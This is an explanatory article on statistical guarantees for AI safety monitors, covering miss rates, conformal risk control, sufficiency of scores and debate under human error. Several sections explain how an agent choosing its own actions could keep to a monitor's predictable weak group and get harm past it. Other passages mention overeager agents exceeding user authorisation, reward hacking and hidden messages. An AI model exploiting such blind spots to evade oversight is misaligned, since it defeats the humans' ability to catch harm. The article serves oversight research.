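# Safety guarantees for AI monitors: unpredictable misses versus bounded failure rates

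## Two promises a safety monitor can make

A safety monitor is a person, program or model that reads an AI system's actions or outputs and judges whether they are harmful. Companies that deploy AI systems use monitors because people cannot check every action. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a developer delegates oversight to a second, cheaper AI model. That model can check far more actions than people can, but it is less accurate than expensive oversight and typically less capable than the system it watches.

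Some harm gets past any realistic monitor, and a developer might make two different guarantees about it. A bounded-error guarantee means that the monitor's failure rate on a stated distribution of cases is below a stated number. An uninformative-miss guarantee means that, given the monitor's score, nothing else a stated observer can know or compute helps predict harm. A monitor can satisfy either guarantee without the other. Which matters more depends largely on whether the monitored system chooses its own actions.

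### Cases, scores and misses

A case is one action or output, along with whatever context the monitor sees. Its outcome is either harm or no harm. The monitor gives each case a score, which is the probability it assigns to harm. It flags cases that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest.

*HARDE* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents while they run, includes the prompt for one such monitor. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's steps so far and the agent's next proposed tool call (a command to an outside program, for instance to send an email). The model returns "allow" or "block" and a suspicion score from 0, for a clearly appropriate action, to 100, for a clearly concerning or deceptive one. Dividing the score by 100 puts it on the same scale as a probability, but it can be read as the probability of harm only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example,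 that about three in ten actions scored 30 are harmful.

A probability of harm can express a limited observer's uncertainty about an action, even though the action itself either is or is not harmful. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory of forecasting, notes that an outcome can be fully determined and yet complex enough to look random to the models that try to predict it.

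A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets pass, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold for flagging lowers one rate and raises the other. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats a monitor as a ranking of cases, with a different pair of rates at every threshold, and observes that any monitor catches more harmful cases if it flags more cases overall. A miss rate is therefore nearly meaningless without a false alarm rate.

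Anthropic has published the false-alarm and miss rates of a widely used monitor. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language model, instead of a human, checks the riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

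The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with Anthropic's two rates that checks 100,000 actions will catch 83 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Roughly five alarms in six are then false, even though the false alarm rate is under half a percent. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors concerned safe runs. This is different from the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe runs that are flagged.

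### Conditional probability and conditional independence

All of these rates are conditional probabilities. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of A among only the cases where B holds. Swapping A and B can greatly change the value. With the numbers just used, the probability that a harmful action passes is 17%, but the probability that a passed action is harmful is about 0.017%, because 17 harmful actions pass alongside some 99,500 harmless ones.

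Two events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third fact if this holds once that fact is known. Queen Mary University of London's *Independence and conditional independence* explains the idea with two colleagues, Norman, who takes the train to work, and Martin, who drives. A train strike delays Norman directly and Martin through the extra traffic.

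Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Let there be a strike on one day in ten. On strike days Norman is late 80% of the time and Martin 50%; on ordinary days each is late 10% of the time, and apart from strikes nothing links their journeys. Over the whole year Norman is late on 17% of days. On the days when Martin is late, that figure rises to 35%, so a manager who has not heard the news can learn something about Norman from Martin's empty desk. A manager who already knows whether there is a strike learns nothing from it. On a strike day the probability that Norman is late is 80% whether or not Martin has arrived, and on an ordinary day it is 10% either way. In symbols, with N for Norman late, M for Martin late and C for whether there is a strike:

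P(N | M, C) = P(N | C)

The strike accounts for everything that Martin's lateness could reveal about Norman's.

### The two guarantees in notation

Let Y = 1 stand for harm, S for the monitor's score and t for the threshold. For misses, the bounded-error guarantee is

P(S < t | Y = 1) < ε

where ε is the stated number and the cases come from a stated distribution. Developers usually support such a claim by testing the monitor on labelled cases and computing a confidence bound. The distribution is part of the claim, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. The classifier that missed 17% of real overeager actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. After later work to strengthen it, the miss rate on a set of attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns readers not to take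 7% as the rate on real traffic.

For the uninformative-miss guarantee, let Z be any piece of information that the observer has or can compute: the type of action, the time of day, the output of another model. The guarantee is

P(Y = 1 | S = v, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | S = v)

for every score v and every value z that can occur with it. This is the equation for the two colleagues again, with harm in Norman's place, the observer's information in Martin's and the score in that of the strike. Exact forms differ in how much they demand and how much error they allow.

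A guarantee of unpredictable misses must specify an observer class, the set of people, programs or models that are claimed to be unable to predict the misses. Without that restriction, no imperfect monitor could meet the guarantee, because an observer who already knew the outcomes could predict every miss. The guarantee also does not limit the number of misses. If harm followed no pattern that the observers could detect, a monitor that gave every action the same low score and flagged nothing would satisfy the equation with a miss rate of 100%.

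### Monitors A and B

Two hypothetical monitors each review the same 100,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful, and neither raises any false alarms. Monitor A misses 5 harmful actions, all in a recognisable group of 50 actions, such as those that touch one obscure configuration file. The other 45 actions in the group are harmless. Monitor B misses 20 harmful actions, scattered so that nobody can predict which of the actions it passes are harmful. Each monitor gives every action it flags the same high score and every action it passes the same low score.

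| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% |
| Actions passed | 99,905 | 99,920 |
| Harm among all passed actions | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Harm among passed actions in A's weak group | 10% | about 0.02% |

By miss rate A is four times as good. A developer who required a miss rate below 10% would accept A and reject B.

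Now suppose an agent can choose its actions and takes only the kind in the group of 50. Monitor A passes all of these, and 5 in 50 (10%) are harmful, so over 1,000 such actions the agent does harm about 100 times without raising an alarm. Under monitor B, whatever kind of action the agent prefers, only 20 in 99,920 of those that pass are harmful, or about 0.02%. Over 1,000 actions, the expected number of harmful ones that pass is 0.2, or less if B flags some of them.

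Only monitor B satisfies the equation for the uninformative-miss guarantee. For monitor A, the probability of harm is 0.005% given a low score, but 10% given a low score and membership of the group, about two thousand times higher. For monitor B, the two probabilities are equal.

If the actions are drawn at random from the 100,000, the ranking reverses. A then lets harm through 5 times in 100,000 and B 20 times. The weak group does not matter here because only one action in 2,000 comes from it. But if the agent takes one action in 500 from the weak group, four times the random share, A lets through as much harm as B, and above that rate A is worse.

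Training that rewards unblocked actions could make even a non-malicious agent drift that way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The judge may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions that people normally face, but trained debaters could still steer towards strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make the debate safe.

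Real misses can have this kind of structure. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's earlier approval covered the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This looks more like monitor A than monitor B. The resemblance is only suggestive, because there were about nine misses (17% of 52 actions) and Anthropic does not report how many harmless actions share the pattern. Without that number, nobody can say how much the pattern raises the probability of harm.

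A weak group need not look dangerous either. Suppose that A's 5 misses were all in a recognisable group of 5,000 actions that contained no other harmful ones. The group's harm rate would be 0.1%, the same as the base rate, so an auditor who looked at all actions together would conclude that membership reveals nothing. Among the actions that A passes, though, the harm rate would be 0.1% inside the group and 0.005% overall. *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, states the general rule that independence and conditional independence do not imply each other. An auditor therefore has to compare actions that received the same score.

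### One idea under several names

The uninformative-miss guarantee has no standard name. Statisticians call one version conditional independence, and forecasters call another calibration. *Defensive Generation* (2026) credits multicalibration to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) and outcome indistinguishability to Dwork and colleagues (2021). The vocabulary is still growing, and *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the closely related notions of "loss OI" and "calibrated multiaccuracy".

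Little of this literature was written about AI monitors, but the application is now explicit. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) aims to produce multicalibrated scores for properties of a language model's answers. Its examples include safety violations and reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). *Unexploitable search*, also from UK AISI, has a related aim but makes a different promise. It tries to randomise an AI system's choice among equally good outputs so that the system cannot use that freedom for a hidden goal. An uninformative-miss guarantee instead concerns what a monitor's score leaves unexplained.

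Conditional independence requires that the observer's information add nothing to the score. Calibration requires that a fraction v of the cases with score v turn out to be harmful. Multiaccuracy requires the average score to be correct in every group of a stated collection, and multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated in each of those groups. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a stated class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the monitor's scores as probabilities.

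## What a bounded failure rate guarantees

A bounded-error guarantee is a limit on a fraction, so its meaning depends on which cases the fraction counts. For a monitor that flags scores of t or more, developers bound one of these:

- the miss rate, P(S < t | Y = 1), which is the share of harmful cases that pass;
- the harm rate among passed cases, P(Y = 1 | S < t);
- the rate of passed harm, P(S < t and Y = 1), which is the share of all cases that are harmful and also pass.

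The rate of passed harm equals the miss rate times the base rate. For monitor B in the previous section, it is 0.02%. The harm rate among passed cases is also 0.02%, because nearly all cases pass. If monitor B caught nothing, that rate would still be only 0.1%, so even without running a monitor, a developer could truthfully promise that under 1% of passed cases are harmful.

The denominator of a failure rate is easy to get wrong. *CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate mobile apps, bounds the rate of harmful actions that the agent carries out autonomously, meaning without asking. The paper concludes that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of the agent's autonomous actions on average. But the formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposed actions autonomously, up to 5% of those autonomous actions could be harmful.

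### Confidence and the rule of three

Nobody knows a monitor's true miss rate, so a developer tests the monitor on labelled cases and reports an upper bound on the rate. If the bound has 95% confidence, the method used to calculate it would give a number at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.

The simplest bound applies when a test finds no misses. Let p be the true miss rate and suppose that the tester draws n harmful cases independently from the stated distribution. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

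(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a monitor misses none of 3,000 labelled harmful cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound is about 0.15%. To show a miss rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million harmful cases with no misses.

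If the test finds misses, the upper bound is the miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that few or fewer. Anthropic found that its auto mode classifier missed roughly nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%, which gives an upper bound of about 28%.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, reports that regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered. The guide says the rule also works within subgroups, such as one age group, but a subgroup has fewer cases, so its bound is weaker. If only 30 of a monitor's 3,000 harmful test cases involve a particular tool, catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that tool is below about 10%.

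*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. The same question applies to the labels used to test a monitor. If the labellers overlook a kind of harm, they mark those cases harmless, and the monitor's failures to flag them don't count as misses. A monitor that overlooks the same kind of harm can therefore have a measured miss rate of zero.

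### Conformal risk control

The rule of three assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before the test. A developer who tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the most convenient one can no longer rely on it. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, uses the data to choose the threshold and still gives a guarantee. To bound a miss rate by ε, a developer would:

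1. Collect n labelled harmful cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Count the misses at each possible threshold.
3. Add one imaginary miss to each count and divide by n + 1.
4. Deploy the highest threshold, which flags the fewest cases, at which the result is still at most ε.

With 999 harmful cases and a target of 5%, the developer can accept a threshold that misses up to 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. The chance of missing the next harmful case is then at most 5%.

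The method requires exchangeability: the n test cases and the next case must be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof uses a hypothetical observer who sees all n + 1 cases and picks the highest threshold at which at most a fraction ε of them are misses. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new case is a miss at that threshold is at most ε. The developer cannot see the new case but has already counted it as a miss. The developer's threshold is therefore never higher than the observer's, and its chance of a miss is no greater.

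To reach a target of 0.1%, this method needs 999 harmful cases with no misses, a third of what the rule of three needs. It needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expected loss is an average over both the calibration data (the cases used to set the threshold) and the new case. A developer who draws an unrepresentative calibration set can therefore get a miss rate above the target. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%.

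*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this average guarantee with a stricter one that holds for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. The monitor uses a second model to score the safety of a language model's output as it is generated, and raises an alarm when the score falls too low. In a test on mathematics problems, with wrong solutions counted as harm, both methods kept the miss rate under control. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues knew of no earlier monitor for language models with a guaranteed miss rate.

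Bounding the miss rate caused false alarms, which were frequent when the permitted miss rate was low. They were more frequent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%. The results also depended on how well the score separated harmful cases from harmless ones, which even a well-placed threshold cannot improve. In a separate test that bounded false alarms instead of misses, a classifier trained for its dataset caught nearly all harmful outputs, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% in conversations where testers had tried to provoke harm.

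The basic method also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Miss rates meet this condition, but the harm rate among passed cases does not. If a monitor passes ten cases, one of them harmful, and a stricter threshold then removes five harmless ones, the rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their basic method can fail by almost any amount on such losses, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to them.

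*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a different method to bound the error rate among the answers that a system releases. It starts with the strictest threshold, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and relaxes the threshold until the bound first exceeds the target. The choice of bound matters a great deal. For 3,000 cases with no errors, at 95% confidence, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how much the errors vary, gives about 2.5% in the form Kotte uses. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Kotte could certify 51 with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that uses the variance, and 80 with a betting test. In that test, an imaginary gambler bets on each case in turn that the error rate is below the target, and a threshold passes if the winnings grow large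 enough.

Kotte also gives the minimum share of answers that any such system must withhold. Suppose that a share μ of all answers is wrong and the system releases a share p of them with an error rate of at most ε. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, μ can be at most εp + (1 − p). The withheld share, 1 − p, must therefore be at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε). A model that is wrong 24% of the time and has a target of 10% must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, however good its score. For monitors of AI agents, harm is usually so rare that the target may already exceed the base rate, in which case the formula does not require them to withhold anything.

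*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid conformal risk control procedure, but it still assumes exchangeability.

### Bounds for a single prompt or action

Some guarantees do not depend on a sample of typical cases. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several models so that the result is almost as safe as the safest of them. They address harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. But a model can compute the probability that it would have produced a given picture, and a picture with a hidden message is typically far more probable under the model that hid it than under other models.

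The algorithm takes k models, the number s of them that the user hopes are safe, and a limit of R rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

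Suppose s = 1 and there are two models, one that would write a particular program with a hidden flaw once in a million times and another that would write it half the time. The average is about 0.25, so the algorithm accepts the flawed program with a probability of about four in a million. Its chance of drawing and accepting the program in any one round is 0.25 × 4/1,000,000, or one in a million, which equals the safer model's rate. In general, the chance of an unsafe output over R rounds is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, including harms that nobody has thought to define. A user cannot get around it with unusual prompts unless the supposedly safe models are themselves unsafe on those prompts.

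The multiple matters less when the safe models' risk is tiny. A safe model is so unlikely to hide a message by accident that ten times the chance is still negligible. Kalai, in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, says that jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) might work on today's models 5% of the time. A bound of ten times that rate, or 50%, is useless.

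The algorithm can answer only when the safe models overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to similar outputs. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability that it fails to answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting that below 1% takes 44 rounds, which multiplies the permitted risk by 44. For long texts, the overlap may be tiny. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its image. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and with four rounds it always answered. But a test of 30 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of around 10%, so the assurance comes mostly from the theorem. The hostile source was also easy to detect because it gave all its probability to its own image.

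*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that the guaranteed multiple for such a system cannot be lower than 1/Z, where Z is the chance that the original algorithm accepts something in one round. A system that must answer can therefore offer only a weak guarantee when models rarely agree.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the probability that a particular action in a particular situation will cause harm. They imagine a committee in which each member holds a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it never underestimates the true probability.

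The method keeps only the plausible theories. It gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrives. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. If a is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays in the set, because the combined probability cannot exceed 1. The highest estimate of harm in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action and at every time. The data need not be independent draws from one distribution, so the bound can still hold if an agent changes its behaviour.

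The guardrail can also be very cautious. In one experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options and "exploded" if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires a share *a* below about 0.00005. When *a* was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and when *a* was close to 1, the agent often exploded. Explosions were common even when the guardrail used the true probabilities and allowed up to 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions at 10% risk each would bring a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guarantee also needs a prior that gives the true theory some weight and an estimator good enough to find the cautious theories. The paper lists preventing an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in that estimator as an open problem.

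### Estimating catastrophe from a model's internals

Testing cannot establish very low rates of catastrophe. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion catastrophe-free runs to show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to estimate such probabilities from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without needing to observe a catastrophe. The developer would then train the model to lower the estimate.

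Besides missing rare failures, sampling can mislead because training has selected the model's weights for looking good to its developers, and possibly for deceiving them. A sample with no failures might show only that the model behaves well on the kind of input its developers sample. ARC therefore looks for "mechanistic" estimates, which don't rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles what has been examined.

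The post illustrates this with the roughly one billion numbers below 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to +40. An ordinary sampling estimate of the average over all the numbers is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the scores balance out and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It therefore counts the unchecked numbers as zero on average, which gives 40/2^30, or almost zero. By the same rule, a thousand harmless runs of a model are no evidence about its other runs, so confidence in those has to come from an argument about how the model works.

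ARC has an estimator for a simple kind of neural network with random weights and bell-curve inputs that is, on average, more efficient than sampling. Trained models are much harder because training gives their weights structure that ARC cannot yet fully describe or use. The plan also requires a description of the inputs the model will meet. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because it considers the natural process that produces the inputs, unlike the model, not to have been optimised to mislead. A successful estimate would therefore still be a rate for a stated input distribution, and it could still be wrong if the inputs changed.

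### When the cases change

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a monitor's threshold stays fixed, its miss rate can rise by at most the distance between the old and new distributions of harmful cases. Monitor A from the previous section reaches this limit. If an agent keeps to the monitor's weak group, the distance is 0.95 and the miss rate rises from 5% to 100%.

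Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a bound for conformal risk control when distributions change. The bound adds up the distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new one. With 999 calibration cases, a distance of only 0.001 per case adds almost 1 to the permitted miss rate, which leaves no useful guarantee. Their method can correct for a shift if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, but an agent that chooses its own actions does not give the developer this information in advance.

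Kotte tested moving a threshold from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate is above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts its threshold after each answer did no better at any of seven adjustment speeds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related technique, conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about the distribution. This is an advantage against an agent that changes its behaviour, but the long-run average can stay on target even if one of the misses is catastrophic.

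The same problem arises when the monitor is a person. Geoffrey Irving's post for UK AISI on human error in debate explicitly assumes that people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Irving proposes a debate that is safe if this assumption holds. One AI system, Alice, argues for a claim, and another, Bob, argues against it and may replace the human judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such set of errors.

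The guarantee then depends on μ, which could be the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily receive) or the induced distribution (the questions trained debaters put to the judge). Trained debaters may steer towards the strange questions that people get wrong, so an error rate of 1% on natural questions could become 100% in the debate. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but they would have to measure people's accuracy on it separately, and again whenever further training changed the questions.

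Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by using more resources, such as a larger team of experts with more time. If they also know μ, which Irving says is hard to know, they can learn something about ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debate stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

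Neither reply fully answers Dai. Comparing ordinary judges with experts measures how often they disagree, so it misses any error that both make. Tuning ε to keep the system useful finds the largest error rate the debate can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate. Irving's assumption is still useful because it states exactly what would have to be true, but it remains unverified for the hardest questions.

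### Auditing a rate

An auditor can usually do better with an AI monitor, because for many actions people can tell afterward whether they caused harm. The auditor first sets the threshold and chooses the distribution, then draws random cases from that distribution and has people label them without seeing the monitor's scores. The auditor then counts the misses and computes the bound.

Labelling is the main expense. At a base rate of one in a thousand, finding 3,000 harmful actions requires labelling about three million random ones. Labelling only actions that the monitor passed is cheaper but can reveal very little. If 3,000 passed actions include no harmful ones, the harm rate among passed actions is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A monitor that catches nothing would have a harm rate of 0.1% among passed actions, the same as the base rate, so this result barely rules out such a monitor.

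Developers can write harmful test cases instead of waiting for real ones, and the bound then applies to the cases they wrote. They can also replace human labellers with a model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a way to limit the most toxic outputs, and it uses an existing toxicity classifier in place of human annotators because human labels are costly. This substitution is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but in a safety audit the bound would cover only what the classifier labels as harmful.

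Even an audit with accurate labels and real cases does not establish which harmful actions the monitor still misses. Suppose a monitor always passes one kind of harmful action, which makes up one in 2,000 of the harmful actions in ordinary use. A random sample of 3,000 harmful actions has a 22% chance of containing none of that kind. In that case, if the monitor catches all the others, the auditor will correctly report a miss rate below 0.1%, but an agent that takes only the missed kind of action will get past the monitor every time.

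## Conditional independence of harm given the score

The uninformative-miss guarantee concerns whether anyone can predict which harmful actions get through, not how many do. In its strongest form, once an observer knows the monitor's score, harm is independent of everything else the observer knows: P(Y = 1 | S = v, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | S = v). Z stands for all of this other information at once, because two facts can be useless separately but informative together. For example, suppose the actions a monitor scores at 0.5% are split equally among new accounts by day, new accounts at night, old accounts by day and old accounts at night. Suppose also that 1% of the actions from new accounts at night and 1% of those from old accounts by day are harmful, and none of the others are. An observer who knows only the account's age or only the time of day still puts the probability of harm at 0.5%, but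 one who knows both can tell whether it is 1% or zero.

By Bayes' rule, the guarantee also means that, among actions with the same score, any feature the observer can see is as common in the harmful ones as in the harmless ones.

### Sufficient scores

Statisticians call a score with this property sufficient. The number of heads in 100 coin tosses is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. Dawid (1979) showed in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* that sufficiency and many other statistical ideas can be expressed as conditional independence. A monitor's score is sufficient for harm if an observer who knows the score could predict harm just as well without any other information.

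Research on fairness in machine learning uses the same condition. There the score might be a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending, and the observer's extra information is the defendant's race or sex. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, separate sufficiency from calibration, because a score can be sufficient and still wrong. If a monitor with perfect scores halves them all, the same actions still share a score, so the scores remain sufficient, but 30% of the actions scored 15% are now harmful. Calibration within every group implies sufficiency, because if a fraction v of the actions with score v is harmful in each group, knowing an action's group doesn't help predict whether it is harmful.

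A sufficient score can also be crude. Liu and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the average outcome for a person's group. A monitor built this way would give every database command the average harm rate of database commands. Its scores would be sufficient with respect to the type of command, but it could not distinguish a harmful database command from a harmless one.

### Conditional mutual information

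Conditional mutual information measures how far a score falls short of sufficiency. It is the amount by which the observer's information reduces uncertainty about harm, on average, once the score is known:

I(Y; Z | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, Z)

H is the average remaining uncertainty, in bits. For an event of probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain event. Conditional mutual information is never negative, and is zero exactly when harm and the observer's information are independent given the score. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett) uses conditional mutual information and a family of similar measures to define a score's deviation from sufficiency.

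For monitor A, which misses 5 harmful actions in a weak group of 50, the uncertainty about whether a passed action is harmful is about 0.00079 bits. Knowing whether the action belongs to the weak group lowers that to 0.00023 bits, so the conditional mutual information is roughly 0.00055 bits. This value is small because harm is rare, but it is 70% of the original uncertainty.

A small conditional mutual information limits how much an observer's guesses can improve. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Reading this text in addition to the prompt can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and the information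 is in natural-log units. The same bound holds with a monitor's score in place of the prompt. For monitor A, the bound is 2.8 percentage points.

When harm is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of what an observer knows. For monitor A, knowing which actions are in the weak group doesn't improve accuracy, because 90% of actions in that group are harmless and "harmless" remains the best guess for every action that passes. But an agent could use the same knowledge to pick actions about 2,000 times as likely to be harmful as the average passed action.

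### The score and the decision to pass

Most users of a monitor see only whether it passed an action, which gives them a different guarantee from the one they would have if they saw the score. Suppose that a monitor with correct scores flags anything at 1% or above. It passes a request to read a file, scored 0.1%, and a request to delete one, scored 0.9%, so the deletion is nine times as likely to be harmful. If half of all passed actions are reads like this and half are deletions like this, 0.5% of passed actions are harmful. A user who knows only that an action passed can improve on that figure by learning whether it is a read or a deletion, but this adds nothing for a user who already knows the score.

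Passed actions from an agent that only deletes files would therefore be harmful more often than the average passed action. The developer can predict this by adding up the scores, which gives the expected number of harmful actions. For a thousand deletions scored at 0.9% each, the sum is nine. This prediction fails for Monitor A's weak group. If Monitor A's scores match the overall harm rate of 0.005% among passed actions, the scores for a thousand actions from that group add up to 0.05 expected harms, when the true figure is about 100. A developer who keeps only the pass-or-flag decisions can't make this kind of prediction.

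If the score is sufficient, an observer who cannot see it can do no better at predicting harm than to guess the score. If the scores are also calibrated and the threshold is 1%, then among the actions that pass, no kind that the observer can recognise is harmful more than 1% of the time.

### Naming the observer

Whether a monitor meets the guarantee depends on what the observer knows, so a developer who doesn't specify the observer hasn't made a definite promise. No imperfect monitor can meet the guarantee against an observer who already knows the outcomes, but even a monitor that assigns scores at random meets it against an observer who knows only the score.

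In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) compares observers by how each sorts all possible inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. One observer is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. A guarantee that holds against the sharper observer also holds against the duller one, but the reverse need not be true. Often neither observer is sharper, because each separates some inputs that the other cannot.

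An outside auditor studies records after the event, possibly for weeks, but may see less context than the monitor did. If the auditor finds a feature that predicts harm among actions with equal scores, the guarantee fails for everyone who can see that feature. If the auditor finds none, a more capable observer might still find one. Mahran proves a similar asymmetry for interpretability probes, which read a model's internal representations. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. But if the probe can give the same reading for different representations, equal readings don't show that the model represents the inputs identically.

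A second monitor is a more convenient observer, since Z is then its score. If that score adds nothing, the original monitor may have extracted everything relevant, or both monitors may have the same blind spots. Mahran shows that adding a monitor to a set lets the set distinguish more inputs only if the new monitor separates a pair of inputs that none of the others does. The new distinction must also bear on harm, so a monitor that could tell British from American spelling would probably not help. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors become more alike as they become good enough to deploy, so agreement between two competent monitors is weak evidence that nobody else can predict their misses. If the second monitor does predict the first one's misses, the developer can at least combine the two scores into a better one.

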